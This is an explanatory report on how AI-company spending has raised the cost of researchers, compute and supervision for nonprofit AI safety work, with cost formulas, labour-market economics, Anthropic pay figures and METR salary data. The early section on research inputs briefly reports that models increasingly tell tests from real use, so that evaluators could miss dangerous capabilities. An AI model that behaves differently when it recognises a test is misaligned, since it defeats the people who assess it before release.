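# The rising cost of researchers and compute for nonprofit AI safety work during the AI investment boom

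## What a donation to AI safety research pays for

AI safety research includes technical work on making AI systems behave as people intend and governance research on the rules and institutions for AI. The technical side covers alignment (training a system to pursue the goals its developers meant), evaluation (measuring what it can do and how it behaves) and interpretability (working out what happens inside it). The companies that build AI do much of this work. Nonprofits, universities and government bodies do the rest, and many of the nonprofits depend on private donors. A $1 million donation to one of these nonprofits mostly pays for people's time, along with the computing power they use and the organisation that supports them.

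Since 2022, these donors have been competing for researchers and computing power with some of the richest companies in history. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX together expect to invest up to $828 billion in data centres, chips and other infrastructure in 2026. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, which covers the largest cloud companies, shows yearly spending rising from $159 billion in 2022 to $777 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, an analysis of five companies' financial filings, finds that spending has grown 70% a year since that model came out in 2023. These figures cover only capital spending, so they roughly indicate demand for computing power but don't show what the companies pay researchers.

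### The five inputs

An AI safety project needs researchers, compute, access to models, senior supervisors, and grantmakers to select it for funding. To see what each contributes, suppose a team wants to know whether a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reported in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which means testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

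The researchers write several hundred scenarios, some that look like tests and some that look like ordinary work. They build the software that runs the model through them, decide what counts as bad behaviour, and check whether any difference they find could have another explanation. This takes programming, statistics and a good sense of how models go wrong, the same skills AI companies hire for.

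Compute is computing power for training, running or studying models. Most nonprofits own little of it, so they rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised chips that run most AI, by the hour, or pay a company according to how much text its model reads and writes. The team in the example has to run every scenario many times, because a model's answers vary, and may then pay for a second model to grade the transcripts. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on additional data, would add to the bill.

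Safety researchers need access to models as well as compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that train such models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. Most outsiders use frontier models through API access, which means they send inputs over the internet and receive outputs but cannot see the model's internal parameters. API access is enough for the team to run the scenarios and count the bad answers. To find out why the answers differ, the team would want to find whatever internal pattern goes with the model recognising a test, suppress it, and run everything again. That requires the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that shape its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, then run, alter and inspect on their own or rented machines.

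According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. For many scientific questions, open-weight models are therefore good substitutes for closed ones. They are a poor guide to what a particular company's newest model will do, and they don't help researchers study models that a company uses internally and has not released. The company decides who can examine those unreleased models, and a larger grant does not change that decision.

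A donation to AI safety research also pays for supervision, which outsiders tend to forget. A supervisor has to judge whether a question deserves six months of work, notice when a supposedly realistic scenario contains a phrase that reveals it is a test, and tell a junior colleague when to stop. Without a supervisor, two able graduates can spend half a year studying an effect created by their own experimental setup. Training programmes face the same limit. MATS, a fellowship for new AI safety researchers, places its fellows under experienced mentors, so it can only grow as fast as it finds mentors, however many people apply.

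Donations also pay for grantmakers, the staff of foundations and funds who find projects, investigate them and recommend how much to give. A large donor's money usually reaches a researcher only after somebody has vetted the project. Luke Muehlhauser runs a team at Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he estimated that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

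That was a recruitment post, and some readers did not believe it. The writer Scott Alexander replied by naming five organisations that could put another $10 million to good use, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder, grants millions after a month or two of investigation by temporary staff. Muehlhauser answered that a group that could use more money may still fall below Coefficient Giving's bar or be waiting in its queue. Most of the new staff time would in any case go into strategy and into recruiting founders to start new organisations, which takes far longer than responding to applications. The two positions are fairly close, because the number of grantmakers a funder needs depends a good deal on how carefully it wants to choose.

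Technical research needs all five inputs, but most governance research needs very little compute. Studying how a regulator should license AI developers takes a laptop and perhaps a chatbot subscription. It also takes people with policy experience, who know how a bill gets through a legislature, how an agency drafts a standard and which official will read a memo. People mostly learn this by working in or near government, and many of the jobs are in Washington or Brussels. Some governance research is technical, such as checking from the outside whether a data centre is complying with an agreement, and needs engineers and hardware as well.

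### Who does the work, and who depends on donors

Frontier AI companies pay for their safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. They have the compute, the models and many of the senior people in-house, and their researchers can study a model months before its release. Donors fund work outside these companies because the companies have little commercial reason to do some of it, and because a company's assessment of its own product is less credible than an outsider's.

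Donations matter most at nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI. METR, based in Berkeley, measures what frontier models can do and what risks they pose. FAR.AI, founded in 2022, works on interpretability, attacks that make models misbehave, and defences against those attacks. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the organisation listed attracting researchers with "competitive, long-term positions" among the uses of its new money. Part of a donation to such a group therefore goes towards keeping up with what other employers offer.

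Universities pay professors from their ordinary budgets, and public research councils support many of the doctoral students. A donation to a university typically adds something extra, such as a postdoctoral position, a few students or a block of GPU time. An extra student can look very cheap to a donor because the university has already paid for the supervisor and the building.

Government institutes run on taxes but also draw on donated money indirectly. The main ones are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the EU's AI Office, which also has regulatory powers. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, describes all three as small teams that must subcontract or borrow outside expertise to fulfil even their basic mandates. It made five grants in the first half of 2026, partly to strengthen regulators' ability to test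 models. A public body may therefore lose a contractor when a company hires staff away from a nonprofit evaluator.

### What a researcher-year costs

To compare what a dollar bought at different times, one needs a unit. A researcher-year is one researcher working full time for one year, with the compute and support that the work needs. Its cost is

**cost of a researcher-year = salary × (1 + benefits rate) + compute + overheads**

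The benefits rate is what the employer pays for payroll taxes, health insurance and pension contributions, as a share of salary. Compute is the year's bill for GPU hours and API use. Overheads are the cost of everything else the employer needs to keep a researcher productive, such as office space, accountants, travel and a share of the supervisor's time.

The figures below are invented and only illustrate how the formula works. They are based on a benefits rate of 30% and a starting salary of $200,000 for technical work and $150,000 for governance work.

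| | Salary and benefits | Compute | Overheads | Researcher-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, at the start | $260,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Technical, salary up by half | $390,000 | $60,000 | $80,000 | $530,000 |
| Technical, GPU hours at half the price but four times as many | $260,000 | $120,000 | $80,000 | $460,000 |
| Governance, at the start | $195,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
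| Governance, salary up by half | $292,500 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $357,500 |

At the starting prices, $4 million buys ten technical researcher-years. If salaries rise by half, it buys about seven and a half. The same percentage rise in pay would cut the number of researcher-years a governance budget buys by slightly more, because pay makes up three quarters of the cost there and cheaper chips would offset almost none of the increase. Governance salaries may not have risen as fast, though, since AI companies compete hardest for engineers.

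The formula leaves out some of what a project needs. It includes the cost of API use but not a company's permission to study an unreleased model. It divides a supervisor's salary across the team, but a group may be unable to find a supervisor. It also omits the grantmaker's salary, which appears in the funder's accounts rather than the project's budget. Finally, the formula gives the cost of a year of work but not how much gets done in that year. If AI tools let a researcher finish twice as many experiments and a researcher-year costs a third more, each experiment costs a third less.

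### What "rising cost" can mean

People who complain that AI safety research has become expensive may have quite different things in mind.

The simplest kind of cost increase is a higher price for the same input. An hour on the same chip, or a year of work from an equally able researcher, costs more even after adjusting for general inflation. This is easy to check for chips, which have model numbers, but hard for people. A nonprofit that freezes salaries while companies raise theirs may end up hiring less experienced people, so its donors get less for their money even though its payroll hasn't risen. AI models could also become more expensive to use. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was growing much faster than supply.

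A project can also cost more because it needs more of an input, even while the price of that input falls. In the table's third row, the price of a GPU hour halves but the compute bill doubles. There are good reasons to expect this in safety work. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now improve models by letting them use more computing power to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Each answer in an experiment then takes more compute. Researchers also have to build longer and more lifelike scenarios for models that recognise tests. Whether this counts as inflation is partly subjective. A team could repeat a 2022 experiment on a 2022 model for very little money, but the result would interest few people.

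Companies also spend far more on AI than outsiders can. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It also found that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. For 2026, lukeprog expected Coefficient Giving to direct about $1 billion from its main funding partner to AI work, which is less than half a day's worth of the $828 billion in company spending that year.

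The widening compute gap between nonprofits and the leading AI companies harms safety research indirectly. A safety method that works on a small model may fail on a very large one, and outsiders may be unable to check. Researchers who want to work at the largest scale have a reason to join a company even if a nonprofit matches the salary. The gap does not by itself make anything more expensive. A nonprofit that could afford 1,000 GPU hours last year may be able to afford 1,500 this year while falling further behind, and much of the world's AI compute still belongs to organizations other than the leading companies.

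Funders can offset higher prices by giving more money. If projects have grown, they can make fewer and larger grants. No plausible donation would close the gap with AI companies, so the practical response is to choose questions that do not depend on scale or to negotiate for access to the companies' own models.

### Price and shortage

Whether a dollar given to AI safety research bought less during the boom is a separate question from whether the work is still short of money. If a researcher-year costs a third more while donations triple, each dollar buys a quarter less, but the total budget still covers more than twice as many researcher-years. Whether the field can fill them depends on how many supervisors it has, how much access AI companies allow and how quickly grantmakers can read proposals. Economists call the input whose shortage currently limits output the binding constraint, and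 it need not be the input whose price has risen most.

If Muehlhauser is right, another good grantmaker would add more research than another million dollars in donations, though Alexander may be right that some organisations are ready to spend that money now.

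## What economic theory predicts when companies bid for the same people

When research funding rises, some of the money pays for more research and some pays the same people more for work they would have done anyway. Economists studied this split long before the AI boom, mostly in the context of government spending. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Austan Goolsbee (1998) argued that a good part of any new money goes to higher wages, because salaries make up most research spending and the number of scientists responds little to pay.

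Goolsbee compared the wages of scientific staff in the Current Population Survey of US households with changes in federal research spending, using data from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of GDP during the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%, according to Paul Romer's *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2001).

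Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, saw no similar rise. This is decent evidence that the gains were linked to defence money rather than part of a general rise in engineers' pay, though Romer calls the data crude, and defence firms may have had other reasons to hire.

Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research subsidies achieve may be 30 to 50% too high, which would mean that about a quarter to a third of the apparent gain in research was higher pay. Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into salaries instead of additional research, which is a stronger claim than that range supports.

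Goolsbee's argument matters for nonprofits because it also covers employers who got no government money. A computer manufacturer without a federal contract still had to pay its electrical engineers more because defence contractors were bidding for them, so it could afford less research of its own. In the AI boom, the new money comes from companies, and nonprofits and universities have to match the wages it pushes up.

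### Paying for more scientists, or paying scientists more

Romer starts from an identity. Spending on researchers, E, equals their number, N, multiplied by their average wage, w:

**E = N × w**

If the number of scientists cannot change, doubling total spending on them can only double their wage. A subsidized firm can still hire more scientists, but only by taking them from other firms. Romer complained that the US government had spent two decades subsidizing companies' demand for scientists, through tax credits and grants, without considering where the scientists would come from. He proposed subsidizing supply instead. The government would pay universities about $1 billion a year to produce more science and engineering graduates, at roughly $10,000 per extra degree, and would fund new fellowships worth $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study.

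In AI safety, a grant that lets a nonprofit offer higher salaries adds to demand for researchers, while a training fellowship such as MATS adds to supply. Higher salaries also add to supply by attracting people into the field. Goolsbee accepted that research subsidies can have this effect, but thought that raising everybody's pay was a roundabout way to recruit.

Romer considered several replies to his own argument. One was that even with a fixed number of scientists, a funder can do some good by moving them to better projects. Romer doubted that government officials could choose projects better than the market does. The reply is much stronger for a safety donor, whose aim is to move researchers into safety work. If a grant persuades someone to leave a job making models more capable and study how those models fail, the number of AI researchers stays the same, but one more of them works on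 safety.

Later evidence suggests that wages absorb less of the money than Goolsbee found. Lokshin and Mohnen (2013), in *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?*, studied a Dutch scheme that pays part of the wage bill for research staff. A 10% increase in the share of the wage that the scheme covered raised research wages by about 2% at first and 2.4% in the long run. *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives*, an earlier analysis of the scheme, found half that effect, and a larger increase in real research investment than in wages. In the US, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, studied what happened after Congress changed the research budgets of five large federal agencies. Increases outside defence led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with returns of 140 to 210%, so higher wages evidently did not absorb all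 the extra money.

### A rule for how far pay rises

How much of the money goes into pay depends on how people and employers react to a higher wage. Two numbers describe this. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which the number of available researchers rises when pay rises by one percent. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which employers cut the number they want to hire when pay rises by one percent. At a wage w, employers want D·w^(−η) researchers and S·w^ε are available, where D and S stand for everything else that affects demand and supply. Pay settles where the two are equal:

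D·w^(−η) = S·w^ε, so w^(ε + η) = D ÷ S

If D grows while S stays the same, then for modest changes

**wage growth ≈ demand growth ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)**

When demand for workers jumps, there are more jobs than people to fill them at the old wage. Pay rises until enough people enter the field and enough employers give up on hiring to close the gap. If either group responds strongly to pay, a small rise is enough.

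Suppose companies' new projects mean that employers would hire 60% more researchers at the old pay. Let the supply elasticity be 1 and the demand elasticity 0.5. Pay then rises by 60 ÷ 1.5 = 40%. As a share of the original number of researchers, the higher pay draws in 40% more and reduces the number employers want to hire by 20%, which together account for the 60%. A nonprofit with an unchanged salary budget can afford 1 ÷ 1.4, or about 71%, of its former researcher-years, a loss of about 29%. This approximation is a little rough for changes this big. Solving the equation exactly gives a pay rise of 37% and a loss of 27%.

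The table applies the rule to the same 60% jump in demand with other elasticities.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Pay | Researchers employed in the whole market | Researcher-years from a fixed salary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +60% | +30% | −38% |
| 1 | 0.5 | +40% | +40% | −29% |
| 3 | 0.5 | +17% | +51% | −15% |
| 1 | 1.3 | +26% | +26% | −21% |
| 1 | 4 | +12% | +12% | −11% |

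With a supply elasticity of 3 instead of 1, the nonprofit's loss falls by about half. The last two rows use the range of demand elasticities that *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) treats as plausible for computer scientists. The paper assumes a range because its data were not enough to estimate the elasticity. The lowest value in that range is well above 0.5, so the 40% example may be too pessimistic. But a company that has already committed billions to chips and believes it is in a race may not care much what a good researcher costs.

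The 60% is not an estimate. Demand has certainly grown, including well beyond the frontier companies. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) cites OECD figures in which the share of firms using AI rose from around 7% to 20% between 2021 and 2025. Those figures don't show how much demand has grown for the kind of person a safety nonprofit wants to hire.

The 29% loss is also calculated as if pay were the only cost. If compute and overheads stay the same, a 40% pay rise would take the cost of a technical researcher-year in the earlier example from $400,000 to $504,000, and the donor would get about 21% fewer researcher-years.

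### When donors bid against one another

Donations raise pay by the same rule as company money. Suppose nonprofits employ 30% of the people in some specialism, and donations to them double. At the old pay, they would hire twice as many people, raising total demand by 30%. With elasticities of 1 and 0.5, pay rises by 20%, so the doubled budgets buy 67% more researcher-years instead of 100% more. A small foundation that gives the same amount as last year gets 17% fewer researcher-years because a larger donor gave more.

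The effect is larger when the specialism is more separate from the wider market for AI researchers. If nonprofits hired from one big pool of AI researchers and employed 2% of it, the same doubling of donations would raise pay by little more than 1%. Donors are more likely to affect pay where companies hire few people and nonprofits hire many, which is probably truer of parts of governance research than of engineering.

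Some bidding among donors wastes money. If two nonprofits compete for a senior researcher who would have worked at one of them anyway, the extra salary produces more research only if the winner is the better place for that person. Bidding does more good when it keeps someone from leaving for a company. Funders can also limit the rise in salaries by increasing their budgets over several years, because the supply of researchers responds more to demand when people have time to retrain.

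### Why nonprofits can pay less, and when that stops working

The rule assumes one wage for everybody, but nonprofits often hire people who could earn more elsewhere. Economists call this gap a compensating differential, which arises because people accept lower pay for a job they like better. Romer cites the economist Scott Stern, who found that people with doctorates strongly prefer to keep doing science and will take a substantial pay cut to do so. This trade-off is hard to see in ordinary pay data because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. In the version published in 2004, Stern avoided this problem by comparing the job offers each biologist received, and found that those with more room for science paid less.

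In AI safety the attraction may be the cause itself, or the freedom to publish an unflattering result about a company's model. Whatever it is, suppose a researcher values it at v dollars a year. The researcher chooses the nonprofit when

nonprofit pay + v ≥ company pay

Suppose a company pays a researcher $300,000, and the researcher would accept $100,000 less to work at a nonprofit (v = $100,000). The nonprofit can then hire this person for $200,000. If company pay rises by 50% to $450,000, the nonprofit has to offer $350,000, which is 75% more than before. A fixed dollar discount therefore makes nonprofit staff cheaper, but their pay rises faster than company pay in percentage terms. If the researcher would instead always give up a third of company pay, the nonprofit's offer has to rise from $200,000 to $300,000, or 50%. In both cases, the nonprofit has to raise pay by at least the same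 percentage as the company.

A nonprofit can keep some of its staff when companies offer more because people differ in v. Someone with a v of $300,000 will stay at $200,000 when a company offers $450,000. A nonprofit that freezes its pay keeps people like that and loses the others. A group of eight may well find enough people with a high v, but a group that wants to grow to eighty will have to recruit people with a lower v and pay them more.

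The discount can also shrink because the company job gets better, for example when a company builds up its own safety team. For a researcher who thinks the important decisions happen inside the companies, v may be zero or negative. A very large pay gap also tempts dedicated researchers, because with a gap of $250,000 a year, a researcher could take the company job, donate much of the difference after tax, and fund a good part of someone else's salary.

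### When more money adds little research

So far the only scarce input has been researchers of one kind. To see what limits a field that needs several inputs, write its output as

Y = F(researchers, compute, model access, supervisors, grantmakers)

and ask how much Y would rise with a little more of one input and the same amount of all the others. Economists call that gain the marginal product. The binding constraint, put formally, is the input for which the gain is largest. Since an hour on a chip and an hour of a supervisor's time are very different things, a fair comparison uses a dollar's worth of each: the marginal product divided by the price. Access to an unreleased model may have no price to divide by, but it can still be the binding constraint.

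Suppose that every researcher needs supervision, and that a supervisor can direct four people. With R researchers and S supervisors, the number of properly supervised researchers is

Y = min(R, 4 × S)

Suppose there are fifty researchers and ten supervisors. Y is then 40, and ten of the researchers work without much guidance. Adding one more supervisor would raise Y by four, while adding another researcher would not change it.

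Now suppose funders add $2 million, and the nonprofits use it to compete for the ten supervisors. If nobody else can do the job, each supervisor's pay rises by $200,000 a year and Y is still 40. This is Romer's fixed supply within a single occupation. Pay can always rise, so a field can spend any amount of extra money without producing more research.

Real organisations are more flexible than this example. A supervisor can take on a fifth researcher and give everyone less attention. Good juniors become supervisors after some years, and a high enough salary may attract an experienced person from a company. In each case, money buys some additional research, but at a worse rate than before. It is also hard to measure how far one input can replace another. For AI companies, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that labour readily substitutes for compute when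 compute is measured as raw computing power, but hardly at all when it is measured in experiments at the scale of frontier models.

Shortages of junior and senior people can make each other worse. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a chapter on the market for scientists with doctorates, notes that employers who cannot find the people they want may accept less qualified ones, who make more mistakes and may need more oversight. A nonprofit that responds to high salaries by hiring less experienced staff therefore needs more of its supervisors' time. If a lack of supervision was already limiting its research, the nonprofit could lose more research than it gained from the salary savings.

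### What earlier booms did to supply

The assumption that no new people enter the field has held up poorly over a decade or so. Romer relied on it partly because US universities awarded about as many computing degrees in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s, even though the personal computer had arrived in between. But those figures stop in 1995, just before the internet boom.

Bound and colleagues report that between 1990 and 2000, the number of computer scientists and software developers with at least a bachelor's degree rose by 161%, while their median pay rose by 18% after inflation. Computer science's share of bachelor's degrees rose from about 2% in 1995 to more than 4% in 2002.

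Taken at face value, those changes imply a supply elasticity of about six, calculated with logarithms because the changes are large. That is surely too high, because supply was also growing for reasons other than pay. India awarded 176,000 first degrees in science and engineering in 1990 and 455,000 in 2000, and a 1990 US law created the H-1B visa for skilled workers. People who had immigrated as adults made up nearly 30% of the growth in computer scientists. Bound and colleagues simulated what would have happened if firms could employ no more foreign computer scientists than in 1994. In their simulation, pay in 2004 would have been 2.8 to 3.8% higher and total employment 3.8 to 9% lower.

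A field as small as AI safety might resemble petroleum engineering more than computing. When oil prices rose in the early 2000s, much of the profession was close to retirement, and starting salaries rose sharply. Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn (2018), in *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, found that US universities quadrupled their output of petroleum engineers between 2003 and 2013, almost entirely with American students. So a narrow specialism can grow a lot if the pay is good, but in this case it took ten years.

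The delay matters to employers who must hire in the meantime. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that students respond strongly to career prospects when deciding whether to study engineering, and that they look ahead to some extent. For instance, they are less keen to enrol when many others are already studying engineering. If students looked only at current salaries, the swings would be bigger. High pay would raise enrolment, the graduates would all arrive together, and pay and enrolment would then fall. Kuehn and Salzman describe these cycles as a known feature of engineering, where training takes years and firms cannot easily find substitutes for the skills.

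In the model that Bound and colleagues use, students choose their subject at 20 and start work at 22. A student who picked computer science in 2023 because of the AI boom could have been working by 2025. Someone who started a doctorate that year will probably finish in 2028 or later, and will need more time before supervising others. People who switch from other occupations arrive sooner, though the model assumes that switching eventually gets harder with age. Supply elasticity is therefore likely to be lower for experienced researchers than for junior ones, and to rise for both as the boom continues.

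New AI researchers also don't automatically become safety researchers. The two groups share much of their training, and the more they share, the more closely their pay should move together. Goolsbee found that electrical engineers gained from defence spending, while civil engineers did not. An interpretability researcher who can write the code to train a large model could work at a company instead, so a nonprofit has to consider company salaries when setting pay. A new engineering graduate may be able to build the software for an evaluation within months, but learning which results to distrust takes much longer. A nonprofit could therefore receive far more applications from capable engineers while experienced supervisors' pay keeps rising.

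## Pay records and job moves since 2022

Anthropic went public in November 2026, and the accounts it published for the sale show what a frontier company pays. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) reported that the company spent $1.7 billion on its employees between July and September, or $106,920 per person per month. At that rate, each employee costs an average of about $1.28 million a year. A nonprofit can compete with the salary portion, but most of the money is paid in shares.

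### Salary and shares at a frontier company

The $1.7 billion covers wages, bonuses, benefits, payroll taxes and share awards for 5,300 employees, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese report on the same filing. *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (EconoTimes, 2026) puts the share awards at $1.07 billion. The table shows the share awards and the remainder per employee, multiplied by four to give yearly figures.

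| | Whole company, one quarter | Per employee, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.63 billion | about $475,000 |
| Share awards | $1.07 billion | about $808,000 |
| Total | $1.70 billion | about $1,283,000 |

These averages include salespeople, lawyers and office staff, so researchers probably earn more. The averages are also a little too low because they divide by 5,300, the headcount on the last day of the quarter. The workforce has grown fivefold since the end of 2024, so there were presumably fewer employees in July. But a few very large awards could lift the average well above what a typical employee gets.

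The $808,000 is an accounting expense, which can be very different from what an employee ends up with. Companies generally value a share award on the day they grant it, then spread that value over the years the employee must stay to earn it. If the share price rises after the grant, the employee gains more than the accounts show.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) calculates that, at the sale price of $83, employees' options and restricted stock units were worth about $43.9 million per worker. This is an average, and the prospectus doesn't show how the awards are spread among employees. An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91 for Anthropic's options. Because the share price had risen so far above that, someone with options on 10,000 shares stood to gain about $800,000 before tax. Restricted stock units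 are promises of shares to people who stay long enough, and employees had not yet earned the ones in this calculation.

It is much harder for a nonprofit to recruit a senior researcher from Anthropic than to recruit a new graduate whom Anthropic also wants. The graduate compares the nonprofit's salary with a new offer, in which the shares start at today's price. The senior researcher may have to give up unvested shares granted when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value, and no plausible nonprofit salary makes up for that. The public sale of Anthropic's shares could eventually help nonprofits, because people who have sold a few million dollars of shares may not care much about their next salary.

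Frontier companies can also afford further pay rises. By Yang's account, Anthropic's staff costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only 15% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Its revenue per employee over the previous year was more than $6.6 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). An employer whose wage bill is small compared with its revenue has little reason to hire fewer people when pay goes up, so its elasticity of demand is likely to be low, which makes pay rise further under the wage rule. A nonprofit spends most of its budget on pay, so it can't absorb raises in the same way.

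The offers that made headlines in 2025 were much larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad*), or $62.5 million a year, nearly fifty times Anthropic's average. Kabir mentions another Meta recruit, with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, who left in September 2026 after one year. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so that person may have received only part of it.

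Anthropic's seven co-founders share about $200 billion almost equally (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). That wealth comes from founding the company, so it is a poor guide to what a recruit can expect. Few of the people a safety nonprofit hopes to hire would get a Meta offer like those above. An ordinary package of around a million dollars a year is much more likely to affect their decisions.

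### METR's advertised salaries

METR, the nonprofit AI evaluator in Berkeley, lists salary ranges in many of its job adverts. It recruits in the same region as the frontier companies and for much the same skills, so these ranges are a useful record of what it costs a nonprofit to compete with them.

| Advertised | Role | Salary range |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2023 | Engineering lead | about $250,000–400,000 |
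| By May 2024 | Research engineer | $180,000–420,000 |
| By May 2024 | Another technical role | $209,000–555,000 |
| By July 2025 | Senior software engineer | $257,795–340,943 |
| November 2025 | Research engineer or scientist, some senior | $257,795–450,885 |
| December 2025 | Research stream lead | $250,000–450,000 |
| March 2026 | Member of technical staff | $285,548–503,116 |
| By June 2026 | Cloud infrastructure engineer | $285,548–428,581 |

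The engineering lead advert has no date, but the phrase "ARC Evals (now METR)" suggests it was written or updated after the group took its present name in December 2023. The job was to run METR's evaluation platform and manage the engineers who built it, so the advert is a poor starting point for a series on researchers' pay.

The research adverts of November 2025 and March 2026 make a better comparison. Between them, the bottom of the range rose by 10.8% and the top by 11.6%, to $503,116. The March advert merged several earlier jobs into one, including the senior post of research stream lead. The merger alone would not have raised the top that far, because METR had advertised the stream lead job in December at almost the same range as the November research job.

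METR's pay for engineers also suggests a general rise. In 2025 its senior software engineers and researchers had the same minimum pay, $257,795. In 2026 its jobs feed listed an infrastructure engineer with a minimum of $285,548, again the same as for researchers (METR, 2026). METR seems to have raised a common pay scale by about 11%. The old minimum was in place by July 2025, so this looks more like an annual raise than four months of rapid inflation.

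A mid-March 2026 copy of a METR advert for a research job with management duties still listed a lower range, $250,000–450,000, though METR added that it might pay "much higher" for exceptional researchers. The copy may have been out of date. In August, METR's advert for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* listed the higher March range again, rounded to $286,000–503,000, so the advertised scale had not changed since the spring.

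The increase over two years depends heavily on which 2024 advert is used as the baseline. The middle of the research engineer range rose 31%, from $300,000 in one 2024 advert to about $394,000 in March 2026. Measured from a 2024 advert with a range of $209,000–555,000, the middle rose only 3% and the top fell. Because such wide ranges cover people at very different levels, METR could have hired more senior people, or paid the same people more, without changing the advert.

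On its *Careers* page, METR advertises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" and matching pension contributions of up to 8% of salary. In the general application form on its jobs feed, it compares its pay only with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area, "excluding equity". With the 30% benefits rate from the earlier example, a salary in the middle of the March range costs METR about $513,000 a year. Anthropic's average for salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes is about $475,000. Anthropic's researchers probably get more cash than its average employee, so METR may still be behind on cash, but most of the gap is in shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer.

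If compute cost $60,000 and overheads $80,000, as in the same example, a researcher-year in the middle of METR's range would have cost about $601,000 in November 2025 and $653,000 in March 2026. A $4 million donation would have bought 6.7 researcher-years in November and 6.1 in March. The true increase may be a little bigger, because overheads, held constant here, also include salaries. For example, when METR had only about 20 staff, it advertised for a Head of People, who would run recruitment and personnel, at $275,000–315,000.

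Most safety nonprofits probably pay less than METR, particularly for jobs that don't need an engineer. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what people in the field have written about hiring, notes that technical jobs typically pay better than fieldbuilding jobs, which involve recruiting, training and connecting people who work on AI safety. An 11% rise at METR is therefore good evidence about the part of the nonprofit market closest to the AI companies, but much weaker evidence about a policy institute in Brussels.

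### Professors, lawyers and economists

Universities also lose researchers to companies, especially those early in their careers. Sanders and Schneier cite a 2025 analysis by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, who built a model from nearly seven million papers. In the model, highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the following year than researchers with ten years' experience and average citations.

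That ratio compares two extremes and doesn't show how many people leave. If one veteran in 10,000 moves each year, about one young star in 100 does, and if one veteran in 1,000 moves, about one young star in ten does. The people most likely to leave would soon have been supervising their own students. A university that loses one of them also loses some of the researchers that person would have trained, and counts of departures don't include that loss.

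AI companies now recruit well beyond computer science. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, reported that Google and Anthropic had hired three leading economics professors since May, from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia, to study what AI does to jobs. Some observers worried that company money could distort how such researchers approach their work. Law360 Pulse's *BigLaw Talent Flows To AI Firms, Often Beyond Legal* reported that dozens of lawyers left top law firms in 2026 for Anthropic, OpenAI, the legal AI company Harvey and others, often for work outside the law. Top law firms pay far more than think tanks, so a think tank is unlikely to outbid AI companies for lawyers whom those firms couldn't keep.

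Governance groups may find these staff especially hard to replace. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that some public posts require living in Washington or Brussels as well as a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Each requirement shrinks the pool of candidates, so a few hires by companies could considerably raise the pay needed to recruit those who remain.

Pay is only part of what draws people away. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford and the University of Texas, where they work, for the AI labs, which they call the "Silicon Tower". Researchers there get early access to the newest models and a great deal of help from AI. At OpenAI, the median researcher's AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for every day of human labour.

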